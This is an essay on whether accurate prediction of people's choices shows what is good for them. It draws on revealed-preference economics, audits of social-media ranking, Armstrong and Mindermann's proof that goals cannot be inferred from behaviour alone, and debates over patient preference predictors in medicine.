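Suppose a grocery app adds a large bag of crisps to a woman's weekly order because it predicts she will eat them, and she does. The app's makers could then make four claims, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| She will choose the crisps | Held-out records of her choices |
| She will be glad she had them | Her later reports, compared with reports from similar weeks without crisps |
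| They are good for her | An account of what makes a life go better, and evidence about whatever matters on that account |
| The app understands why they are good for her | Correct advice when the thing that makes them good for her changes |

She may eat the crisps and wish she hadn't, or enjoy them for years while they raise her blood pressure. Even whether she is glad to have them is hard to establish. If she rates evenings with crisps at 6 out of 10 and other evenings at 7, that counts against the crisps, unless she eats them mainly after bad days. The makers could find out by leaving the crisps out of randomly chosen orders and comparing her ratings for weeks with and without them.

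Understanding why something is good for her takes still more. Suppose the crisps are good for her because she shares them with her teenage son on film nights, almost the only times he talks to her. An app that represented this would switch to suggesting popcorn if he stopped liking crisps. It would have no basis for that suggestion if it had found only that mothers of teenagers report better weeks when they buy crisps.

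Nearly all accuracy figures for choice predictors are evidence only that people will choose as predicted. The predictors' makers need a further argument to show what is good for those people.

### The case that choices are enough

Many economists measure a person's welfare by what she chooses. The method, called revealed preference, goes back to a 1938 article by Paul Samuelson. If a woman buys crisps when she could have had fruit for the same money, she reveals that she prefers crisps. As long as her choices don't go round in a circle (crisps over fruit, fruit over nuts, nuts over crisps), an economist can give each option a number so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. If that number also measures her welfare, anyone who can predict all her choices knows what is best for her.

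The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach against colleagues who wanted to bring in psychology and brain science. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), they discuss the proposal that economists should measure welfare by "true utility" (what makes people happy) instead of "choice utility" (what governs their choices). They answer, in the slides for a talk called *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, that the economist's notion of welfare is "a definition, not a theory". Evidence about the brain can't disprove a definition, so critics can only offer another one, and Gul and Pesendorfer thought these critics had none.

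Camerer replied in *The case for mindful economics* that nobody can debate a definition, and that this one only puts the boundary of economics where Gul and Pesendorfer would like it to be. The definition also doesn't help the makers of the grocery app. If "the crisps improve her welfare" just means that she chooses them, telling a customer this can't reassure her when she already knows she chooses them and wonders whether she should.

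A better reason for relying on choices is respect for the person who makes them. Thoma (2020) describes an anti-paternalist ideal on which an economist should be able to show each citizen that a policy is in her interests, and can do so only by appealing to her interests as she sees them. Daniel Hausman argues in *Hedonism and welfare economics* (2010) that happiness is too ambiguous to replace preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare.

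But economists who base welfare on choice often want more than a record of choices. Douglas Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, also uses people's reports of their well-being to help work out what they would choose if correctly informed. Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, would have regulators respect people's choices about their own lives by default, but only if those choices are informed and reasonably free of bias. Regulators can't tell from a purchase record alone whether a customer was informed, for example whether they had read the label.

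Defenders of revealed preference have a good answer to cases of temptation: look at more choices. Gul and Pesendorfer built a model in which people choose between menus as well as between items on a menu. Suppose the woman is happiest with only fruit in the house, but when there are crisps too, she would rather eat them than suffer the strain of resisting. If she doesn't buy crisps but eats them whenever someone else brings them home, the model can fit both choices without either counting as a mistake.

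Some wishes don't show up in choices between menus either. Behavioural economists discuss the case of Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly hopes that somebody else will take over and give her all of it. If an economist offers her that arrangement, she declines, because accepting would make her responsible again. A perfect predictor of Norma's choices would forecast the equal split and the refusal, but neither forecast would reveal what she hopes for.

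### Harari on algorithms that know us better

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a bolder argument in *Homo Deus* (2016). He thinks people are poor judges of their own lives, partly because they remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. To advise someone well, a computer with access to their messages, purchases and heartbeat would only have to be a better judge than they are. Harari imagines someone asking Google which of two suitors to choose. Google recommends the one more likely to satisfy them in the long run, and warns that they are giving too much weight to the other's looks.

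The argument is plausible up to a point, since people do misjudge what will make them happy. But Google could not give this advice from a record of whom people choose, because that record would reflect the same mistake about looks. Google would need data on how satisfied people were years later, and predicting satisfaction is different from predicting choice.

Harari supports his case with a study by Youyou and colleagues that compared a computer with people's friends. But the only life outcome on which the computer did not beat the friends was life satisfaction, the outcome closest to what is good for a person.

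### The smart pantry and the submarine

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case against relying on choices. They imagine a smart pantry that records what its owner eats and restocks itself to match. It never runs out of milk, and it orders samples of unfamiliar foods that she turns out to like. But she can't stop eating Doritos when they are in front of her, so before the pantry arrived she kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more of them, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

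In the example, the makers earn money only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it to friends, so they don't want to overfeed anyone. They wanted to know what she would like to have in the house, but they trained the pantry to predict what she will eat.

A defender of revealed preference could rightly object that the pantry's data left out half the evidence, because buying small bags was also a choice. A pantry trained on her old shopping receipts would have done better. But the full record would contain restraint at the shop and bingeing at home. Someone would still have to decide which of the two shows what she wants, and better forecasts of both would not settle that.

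Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. A researcher wants to learn about a mental state, such as a considered preference, but the data record only behaviour, which reflects that state imperfectly. The researcher therefore needs a model of how the mental state produces the behaviour, and must then invert that model to infer the state.

They compare the task to sonar. A submarine commander can't see outside, and has only the time that a pulse of sound takes to return. Physics turns this time into a distance:

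$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{speed of sound in water} \times \text{time}}{2}$$

Years of eating records can improve a forecast of how many Doritos someone will eat without showing how many she would like to eat. Similarly, timing more sonar echoes, however precisely, does not correct a wrong assumption about the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and saltiness. If an echo returns after 4 seconds and we assume a speed of 1,500 metres a second, we calculate that the object is 3,000 metres away. If the speed is really 1,450 metres a second, the object is only 2,900 metres away.

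The same problem affects software that imitates experts. Programs that read X-rays usually learn to predict radiologists' reports on earlier X-rays. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and a program will learn the mistakes they make when tired along with their expertise. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers don't usually record how long the radiologist had been working.

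Baseball umpires are a clearer case, because the rule book defines the correct answer. The strike zone is a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in a shorter, wider oval. A robot that predicted their calls perfectly would use the oval. Anyone can tell that the oval is wrong by checking the rules, but no rules define how many Doritos a person really wants.

Inversion can succeed in simpler cases. People tend to click on the first few search results even when better ones appear further down. Researchers measured this habit with eye tracking, and engineers then corrected for it when using clicks to judge how good a page was.

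### What an audit of Facebook found

Kleinberg and colleagues' main real-world evidence comes from Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*. This study starts from the idea that people are more prejudiced when they act quickly than when they stop to think. It describes the chance that a user engages with a post as follows:

$$\Pr(\text{engage}) = \frac{e^{u(1-bg)}}{1+e^{u(1-bg)}}$$

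Here *u* is how much the user wants to see the post, and *g* is 1 if the post comes from someone of another group and 0 otherwise. The bias, *b*, is larger when people act quickly. Suppose a user equally wants to see two posts, one from her own group and one from another, so *u* is 1 for both. She engages with the post from her own group 73% of the time. She engages with the other post 62% of the time if she is scrolling fast and *b* is 0.5, and 71% of the time if she is choosing carefully and *b* is 0.1. An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted engagement will put the post from her own group first in both cases, but the gap between its predictions for the two posts will be larger if it learned from fast scrolling.

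Agan and colleagues first tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose between films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested they belonged to the participant's own group or to another one. Some participants had to choose quickly. An algorithm trained on these hurried choices ranked recommendations from the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with only about one place higher for an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices.

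For the audit, 662 American Facebook users shared their screens during a video call. They rated posts from the first 60 in their feed on a scale from 1 to 7, according to how much they wanted to see them, while an interviewer noted the apparent race of each poster. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those from their own racial group 1.19 places higher. The users' ratings showed no preference for their own group. In India, where the researchers audited 200 users and compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places.

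The researchers had not told the users that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. This makes it less likely that the users hid a real preference to look unprejudiced.

The researchers also audited People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users say they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, and the audit detected no bias in these suggestions. This fits the theory, but the comparison is imperfect. For suggested friends, the researchers asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to befriend them, and the two algorithms differ in other ways that outsiders can't see. The laboratory experiment is therefore better evidence than the audit that haste causes the bias, though the audit better supports the claim that a widely used algorithm gives people something other than what they say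 they want.

### Engagement compared with what Twitter users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, made a more direct comparison on Twitter (now X). At the time, Twitter chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the ten tweets this algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

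Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 of a standard deviation higher overall than the recent ones. They rated its political tweets 0.18 of a standard deviation lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm also picked angrier tweets, and users felt worse about their political opponents after reading its selection.

The algorithm did increase engagement, as it was built to do. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) likewise found that people assigned to that feed used the site more and engaged with more tweets. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted to see, and only slightly useful for tweets in general.

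What people say they want may not be good for them either. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users might like such a feed and still be worse informed for reading it.

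This result also differs from that of the Facebook audit, where the bias towards people's own group disappeared when they were asked what they wanted. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, unlike the racial and religious bias on Facebook. But they had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and a larger pool might have included tweets from polite opponents that users would have welcomed.

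Companies can also change the target without asking users to rate every post. Northwestern University (2026) reports a test of a feed that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower. The feed exposed people to less toxic content than an engagement-based feed did, and they enjoyed the platform just as much.

### How perfect prediction fits opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that these gaps would remain even if the computer had a complete record of what people do. They imagine an observer who already knows what a person will do in every possible situation. Bellot and colleagues' observer knew less and had to guess how an agent would act in new conditions.

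Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and lapses. Together they produce the policy, *π*, which is what the person does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows *π* and wants to find *R*. But many pairs of planner and reward give the same *π*, including these two:

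$$(p_g,\ R_\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad (-p_g,\ -R_\pi)$$

*R<sub>π</sub>* gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner, *p<sub>g</sub>*, always takes the action with the highest number. The minus signs in the second pair reverse both parts, so the person wants the opposite of everything she does, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest number. The table applies both pairs to the woman with crisps in her cupboard.

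| Assumption about her | Value of eating them | Value of leaving them | Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She always does what she most wants | 1 | 0 | Take the highest | She eats them |
| She always does what she least wants | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest | She eats them |

The same trick works on a realistic account of a person. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as if its sign were reversed, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then:

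$$-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

If *p* and *R* describe a woman who wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to temptation, then −*p* and −*R* describe a woman who wants to be ill but is very bad at achieving this. Both pairs predict all the same behaviour. A third pair gives her no wants and a planner that simply carries out *π*, an extreme form of the view that choices have no reasons behind them.

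Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair has to contain enough information to produce *π*, and the greedy pair, its reverse and the pair with no wants add only a few lines to that, so they are among the simplest possible. A realistic account is probably much longer, though the argument for this is informal, because it has to specify every bias, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without that argument, simplicity can't separate a realistic account from its opposite, because reversing the signs adds almost nothing to the length of any program.

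An assistant that guessed a person's goal wrong could do a great deal of harm. Whatever the assistant does, there is some possible goal for which the result falls short of the best achievable outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

A poker hand shows how opposite goals could lead to the same choice in real life. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards. Bob is playing as if he had them, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may be calling because she wants his money and has calculated from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may be calling because she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his manner that he isn't bluffing.

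### Assumptions and data that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people who see a woman look both ways before crossing the road don't think she is trying to get run over. People judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Since the proof applies to people as much as to computers, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they are about what counts as acting sensibly.

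Even the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out many accounts, including the one in which the woman wants to be ill. But it doesn't settle less extreme disagreements. Perhaps she loves crisps and kept small bags only because she had picked up a silly idea about dieting, or perhaps she wants to eat less and gives in when she is tired. She is fairly sensible on both accounts, and both fit everything she has bought and eaten.

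An obvious next step is to ask her, as the Facebook and Twitter researchers reasonably did, but they had to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. Speaking is also behaviour, so an account that reverses her wants can still fit her answers if it supposes that she says the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

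Another option is to look inside the person. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the variable called "cards" stands for the cards, and the variables in a human brain have no names. Brain research may narrow the possibilities further, and Camerer describes early studies that link brain activity to how people choose. Even so, somebody would have to decide which kinds of brain activity count as wanting and which count as a lapse.

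Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore shows that predicting people's behaviour more accurately can't supply the missing knowledge of their goals, though it doesn't show that those goals are unknowable. A company that claims to know what its customers want must be relying on assumptions about them, and critics can ask what these are and whether the customers would accept them.

The problem is worse when the predictor can influence the person. A company may show people a manipulative advertisement, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. The smart pantry could make its forecasts more accurate by filling the house with Doritos until she ate them every night, even though this would harm her.

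### Learning regret from a small survey

Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal for solving inversion problems gives some support to the view that correlates are enough. Asking every user about every product would cost too much, so they suggest asking a small sample and extending the answers to similar people. A survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old school athletes feel less torn about it. The pantry could then apply a rule based on age to everyone.

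This is prediction from correlates with a better target. Suppose 80% of the 50-year-olds in the survey regret eating that many, compared with 10% of the athletes. The pantry needs only a birth date and a list of hobbies to apply the rule, and its program doesn't have to represent health, clothes or self-control. Kosinski and colleagues used much the same method to predict personality scores from page likes. If the method works, the pantry's makers can claim, without modelling an owner's reasons, that she will probably be glad of what it orders.

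The proposal still needs some psychology. Someone has to realise that regret is worth asking about, and to word the questions so that people answer thoughtfully. The makers would also need a theory of how bias changes with deliberation if they wanted to replace the survey with behaviour that takes more thought, such as writing a comment instead of clicking. Suppose a feed ranks posts from the user's own group 6 places too high when it learns from clicks, and 4 places too high when it learns from comments. If it learned from fully deliberate choices, the error might fall to 2 places or to none, or stay at 4. The data include no choices more deliberate than comments, so the makers would need the theory to estimate the error.

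Even if the survey succeeds, a fifth of the 50-year-olds get fewer Doritos than they would like. More information about each person might reduce that share, though it has so far helped digital twins little on unfamiliar questions. The rule also depends on the link between age and regret lasting, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. If the manufacturer brings out a version with half the calories, owners who worried about their weight may stop regretting eating them, but those who worried about salt will not. Someone who knew their reasons could tell the two groups apart, but the pantry, like the café's till, would need new data.

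A deeper objection is that regret may not deserve this authority. A woman might regret the Doritos because an advertisement made her ashamed of her body, and her judgement the next morning isn't obviously wiser than her judgement the night before. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without psychological mistakes. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assumes that this inner agent has preferences economists can recover.

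Bernheim thinks it likely that people combine the many sides of an experience into an overall verdict only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. If so, a survey about regret partly creates the preference it measures. Chater makes a similar claim about beliefs and desires in general. Kleinberg and colleagues say that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences", and use the term to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. That is a sensible working definition, but it is also a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

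### How the answer depends on the theory of well-being

Whether a good forecast of regret is also a forecast of what is good for someone depends on what makes a life go better.

A hedonist would say the pantry's makers should ask about pleasure instead of regret, since a person can regret an evening she enjoyed. They could ask owners how they feel at random moments over several months, vary what the pantry orders, and train it to predict how its orders change those feelings. If people report their feelings honestly and the study runs long enough to include later effects on their health, a predictor built entirely on correlates could support the claim that its orders are good for most of its owners, without representing anyone's reasons.

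The makers face a harder task if a desire theorist counts what people would want after informed and unhurried reflection. Hardly anyone has reflected like this about Doritos, so there are no records to train on. The makers could give a sample of owners the facts about salt and weight, allow them a week to think, and use their conclusions to predict those of similar people. Reasons matter more here, because new information affects people differently depending on what they care about. Two owners of the same age who eat the same amount may disagree once they know the risks, if one cares most about seeing her grandchildren grow up and the other about enjoying the next ten years.

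On an objective-list theory, neither pleasure nor regret determines what is good for a person. If health and friendship are on the list, the makers can measure them and predict them from correlates, perhaps more easily than they could predict considered preferences. But they can't derive the list itself from any amount of data about what people do. Sunstein raises a similar concern that regulators may sometimes override even informed choices, because the ends people choose might make their lives go less well. And if running one's own life is on the list, a pantry that quietly limits its owner's Doritos could take away something good for her while improving her diet.

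On any of these theories, a predictor can be right about what is good for most people and still give someone bad advice because it doesn't represent why the thing is good. Suppose the makers of the travel app survey thousands of commuters and find that those who move to a flat on their usual bus route are healthier, happier and glad they moved. This would be fair evidence for recommending such a move to a typical passenger. But the commuter who takes the bus to visit his sister in hospital might sign a two-year lease on this advice two weeks before she goes home, when he will no longer have that reason to take the bus.

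## Predicting what patients would want

An unconscious patient can't turn down a treatment that other people choose for her. Some bioethicists want to help those people decide by using a patient preference predictor, a computer program that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops, and lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She never wrote an advance directive, a document that records which treatments someone would want, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have chosen. Most people don't write a directive, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation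 they end up in.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

In many countries, the relative or other surrogate who decides for a patient who can't decide for herself is supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to, and the ethical claim that other people should do what she would have decided. When surrogates don't know what the patient would want, they traditionally fall back on the best-interests standard. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that under this standard, a surrogate picks the option that best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

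Suppose a retired singer is unconscious and needs an operation that would save her life but destroy her voice. She has always told her family that she would rather die than lose it. A surrogate using substituted judgment would refuse the operation. A surrogate deciding by her best interests might approve it, because she would probably adapt and she adores her grandchildren.

A predictor helps only with the factual question. It supports the weakest of the four claims that the grocery app's makers could make, that the person would choose this option. But if the ethical claim is right, the predictor's makers don't have to show that the choice would be good for her, which makes medicine an unusually favourable case for choice prediction.

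### How often families guess right

To measure surrogates' accuracy, researchers ask people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 imagined situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had already discussed what the patient wanted.

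According to Earp and colleagues, surrogates predict patients' preferences only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better, which is when those preferences matter most. Surrogates may partly be reporting their own preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

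In 2000, Smucker and colleagues found that predicting the most common preference matched elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as the patients' chosen surrogates did. Like Meehl's similar result with clinicians, this is easy to overstate. A husband may know that his wife hates being a burden but, because he can't bear to lose her, still predict that she would want to live. Someone else could use what he knows about her reasons to make a better prediction.

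### Predicting from demographics

If the most common answer predicts a patient's choice as well as a close relative does, a forecast based on people similar to the patient might do better. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, suggested that a doctor could enter a patient's characteristics into a database and learn, for example, that 90% of similar people would want a breathing tube in her situation.

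Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would then use these answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. A very preliminary version, using only a few characteristics, predicted patients' preferences about as well as their surrogates did.

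The model relies on correlates of patients' preferences. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who defend the proposal, give the example of people born in the American Midwest, who might be less likely than those born in the Northeast to want aggressive treatment at the end of life. Their birthplace need not cause this preference, and might instead be correlated with something harder to measure, such as a reluctance to burden others.

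### The problem of naked statistical evidence

Many people feel uneasy about making life-and-death decisions this way. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares their unease with a legal puzzle adapted from the 1945 Massachusetts case Smith v. Rapid Transit.

A blue bus hits a woman's car, and the court only has to decide who owned it. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says it was a Red Bus Company bus. To win a civil case against Blue Bus, the woman has to show that her claim is more likely than not. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time. The probability that the bus belonged to Blue Bus is then:

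$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.2}{0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 0.8} \approx 0.96$$

Most American courts would still not find against the company. Legal scholars call the 99% figure naked statistical evidence, and they generally agree that the woman also needs evidence about this particular bus, such as a second witness who identifies it as a Blue Bus.

Sharadin's medical version is deliberately extreme, and he stresses that nobody recommends it. A patient has an advance directive refusing a certain kind of care. The hospital provides the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with her characteristics want it and people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences. She seems to have a serious complaint, even if the statistics are a better guide to her preference than her directive is.

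One explanation is that the hospital has insulted her autonomy by treating her preference as a product of her age and sex, when she formed it for reasons of her own. Sharadin is more inclined to think that this is a misunderstanding. He imagines bringing wine to a dinner because his host listens to National Public Radio and its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. She might take offence if she thinks he believes the radio formed her taste, but she would have no good reason to stay offended once he explained that he had only used the statistic to find something she would like. He concludes only that anyone troubled by naked statistics in court should also be troubled by them in hospital.

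The wine example leaves out one source of unease. The 99% figure would be the same whichever company's bus had hit the car. Similarly, a demographic forecast is the same for two women of the same age, education and religion, even if one has spent years telling friends that she dreads being kept alive by machines.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler answer this well. The woman's friends could tell the doctors what she said, and most ways of using the predictor allow such evidence. They also point out that a court presumes the company isn't liable and needs strong evidence to find otherwise. Doctors, by contrast, would mostly use the predictor where there is no default treatment, such as when a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia would need a ventilator to survive. The statistics would be naked only for patients who have left no sign of their wishes and have no friends or relatives.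 For those patients, a forecast from correlates may be the best evidence there is.

### Evidence the patient would reject

The philosopher Stephen John agrees with Sharadin that a forecast doesn't have to imply anything about causes, but he has a different objection. He imagines Jane, who was brought up in a church and later decided on reflection that its teachings were true. A program that predicts her preference from her religion relies on something she regards as relevant, and she might use the program to work out what she thinks about a complicated case. If it predicts the same preference from her age, which plays no part in how she sees herself, it gets the right answer in a way she wouldn't endorse.

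John thinks respecting someone's autonomy includes using categories they would use themselves. He says he might prefer a birthday present his son chose by trying to think like him, even if Amazon were more likely to pick what he wanted. But he accepts that respecting patients also includes giving them the treatment they want, so he doesn't rule out using the predictor.

Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that the program treats Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for giving her one treatment rather than another. In their example, an unconscious patient called Tilquin was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it when deciding for her. The program has a 75% chance of matching her preference if her surrogate enters her birthplace, and 55% if he leaves it out. Among 100 such patients, leaving it out would result in 20 more receiving a treatment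 they didn't want. The three argue that autonomy concerns how a person's own life goes, which includes Tilquin's treatment but not the way her surrogate chose it. Her wish about her birthplace still counts, but it has to be weighed against her autonomy.

They also imagine a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by correctly guessing which treatments you would want. Most people would want their spouse to use whatever method worked best. The example is less convincing than Tilquin's case, because the prize makes accuracy the only thing that matters. A person could want their spouse to win the money by any method and still want to be understood when dying.

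Their survey evidence is stronger. In the largest survey they found, nearly 80% of patients wanted doctors or relatives to use a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Of all the patients surveyed, 54% wanted their family to receive the forecast, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it even then. Only 15% didn't want anyone to use it. Many patients want their family involved, but only 21.8% put this first when their family didn't know which treatment they would prefer.

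The survey doesn't resolve the objection for everyone. Mainz (2022) argues in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences* that people's preferences about how others predict their choices give a further reason against the predictor, though perhaps not a decisive one. Hospitals could let people refuse it in advance, but this wouldn't protect those who never heard of it and would have refused if they had.

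### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised predictor partly to meet these objections. Its developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, social media posts and health records. While still well, people could provide more data by answering questions about imagined treatments or playing games that make them trade one value against another. Relatives could also contribute what they know. The developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it during training.

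Doctors and relatives could then ask the model which treatment the patient would want, how far she would want her family involved and how sure she would be. Most women like the 26-year-old might not want doctors to keep feeding them, but her own messages might be evidence that she would. The model might also predict her choices in situations that no survey had covered.

The evidence for all this was indirect. A model trained on papers by three members of the team had reproduced their style and arguments. Another, trained on Daniel Dennett's writings, had produced convincing versions of his answers to new philosophical questions. But a model can imitate how Dennett argues without being able to predict whether he would accept a ventilator.

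### Reasons or finer correlates

Earp and colleagues argue that the personalised predictor would reflect each patient's own reasons and values more directly. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that this depends on what the patient left behind. If she wrote messages about what she would want, or about beliefs that bear directly on the decision, her family would do better to read them. They could then see when she wrote each message, to whom, and whether she was joking, information that the model would lose in training.

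If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer, perhaps in the patient's own style. It might base that answer on a correlation between refusing life support and ordering Chinese food or watching horror films. This would be the demographic method with stranger correlates, and it would be more misleading because the answer would look personal. Marchegiani would prefer a program that searches the patient's records and shows relatives the relevant passages word for word.

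This objection is strong, but it applies less well to the cases in between. Suppose a woman never wrote about medical treatment, but her messages over ten years show that she moved out of her daughter's house, turned down a stairlift and complained whenever a neighbour carried her shopping. The messages don't show whether she would accept a life of constant nursing care, but together they suggest how much she values her independence. A search program could find them, but her relatives would still have to combine dozens of weak clues, and a model might do that better than they could.

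A model that combined the clues correctly might represent her wish for independence, or might have learned only that people who write such messages tend to refuse nursing care. Asking it to explain itself wouldn't show which of these was true. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a predictor that cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like a friend's father after a stroke. Relatives could check that the email exists, but that wouldn't show that the model relied on it. People in the choice-blindness experiments also gave plausible reasons that had played no part in their choices.

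Researchers could test whether the model represents this man's reason by changing one detail at a time. If it does, it should predict that he would refuse life support if he could never communicate again, and accept it if he would be paralysed but able to talk. Its forecast should also become less certain if they retrain it without the email. If it predicts refusal after any severe injury, with or without the email, it has probably learned what people like him usually want.

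In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues doubt that the predictor has to understand a patient's reasons. If a grandfather would want no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody knows why. They are right about the situation he had in mind, though his reasons would matter if something he hadn't considered came up. But if knowing what he wants is enough, the objection to the demographic predictor is also much weaker, and the main argument for the personalised version has to be that it is more accurate.

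### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, Earp and colleagues were still prototyping their full system and had not formally tested it, so nobody yet knows whether it is more accurate. The nearest thing to a test is Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of health and ageing. The researchers trained models to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). One model used demographic facts, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences.

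All three models predicted the participants' answers better than the participants' own partners did. The highest average accuracy on held-out participants was 70.6%. This is barely above the 68% that Shalowitz and colleagues found for surrogates, but those surrogates answered different questions, so the comparison with partners is more informative.

The figure also needs a baseline. If 65% of participants wanted CPR, for example, predicting yes for everyone would have been 65% accurate, and all the information about individuals would have added less than six points. The third model was more personal than the others, but it used survey data and not anyone's emails, so we can learn little from it about a language model trained on a patient's writings.

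What people say about CPR may be a poor guide to what they want. Fewer than 20% of patients survive a cardiac arrest in hospital, and patients often overestimate the benefits of CPR, according to The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, who analysed 1,469 people's answers in the Swiss part of the same survey, warn that false beliefs about survival may shape people's stated preferences. A model that predicted those answers perfectly would also reproduce the false beliefs. This is the inversion problem again, since a surrogate presumably wants to know what the patient would choose if she knew the odds.

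Health records can also mislead a model about what patients want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. Suppose a man refuses such an order because he fears that doctors would then neglect him. He wants a doctor he can trust, but a model trained on his records might conclude that he wants every possible treatment.

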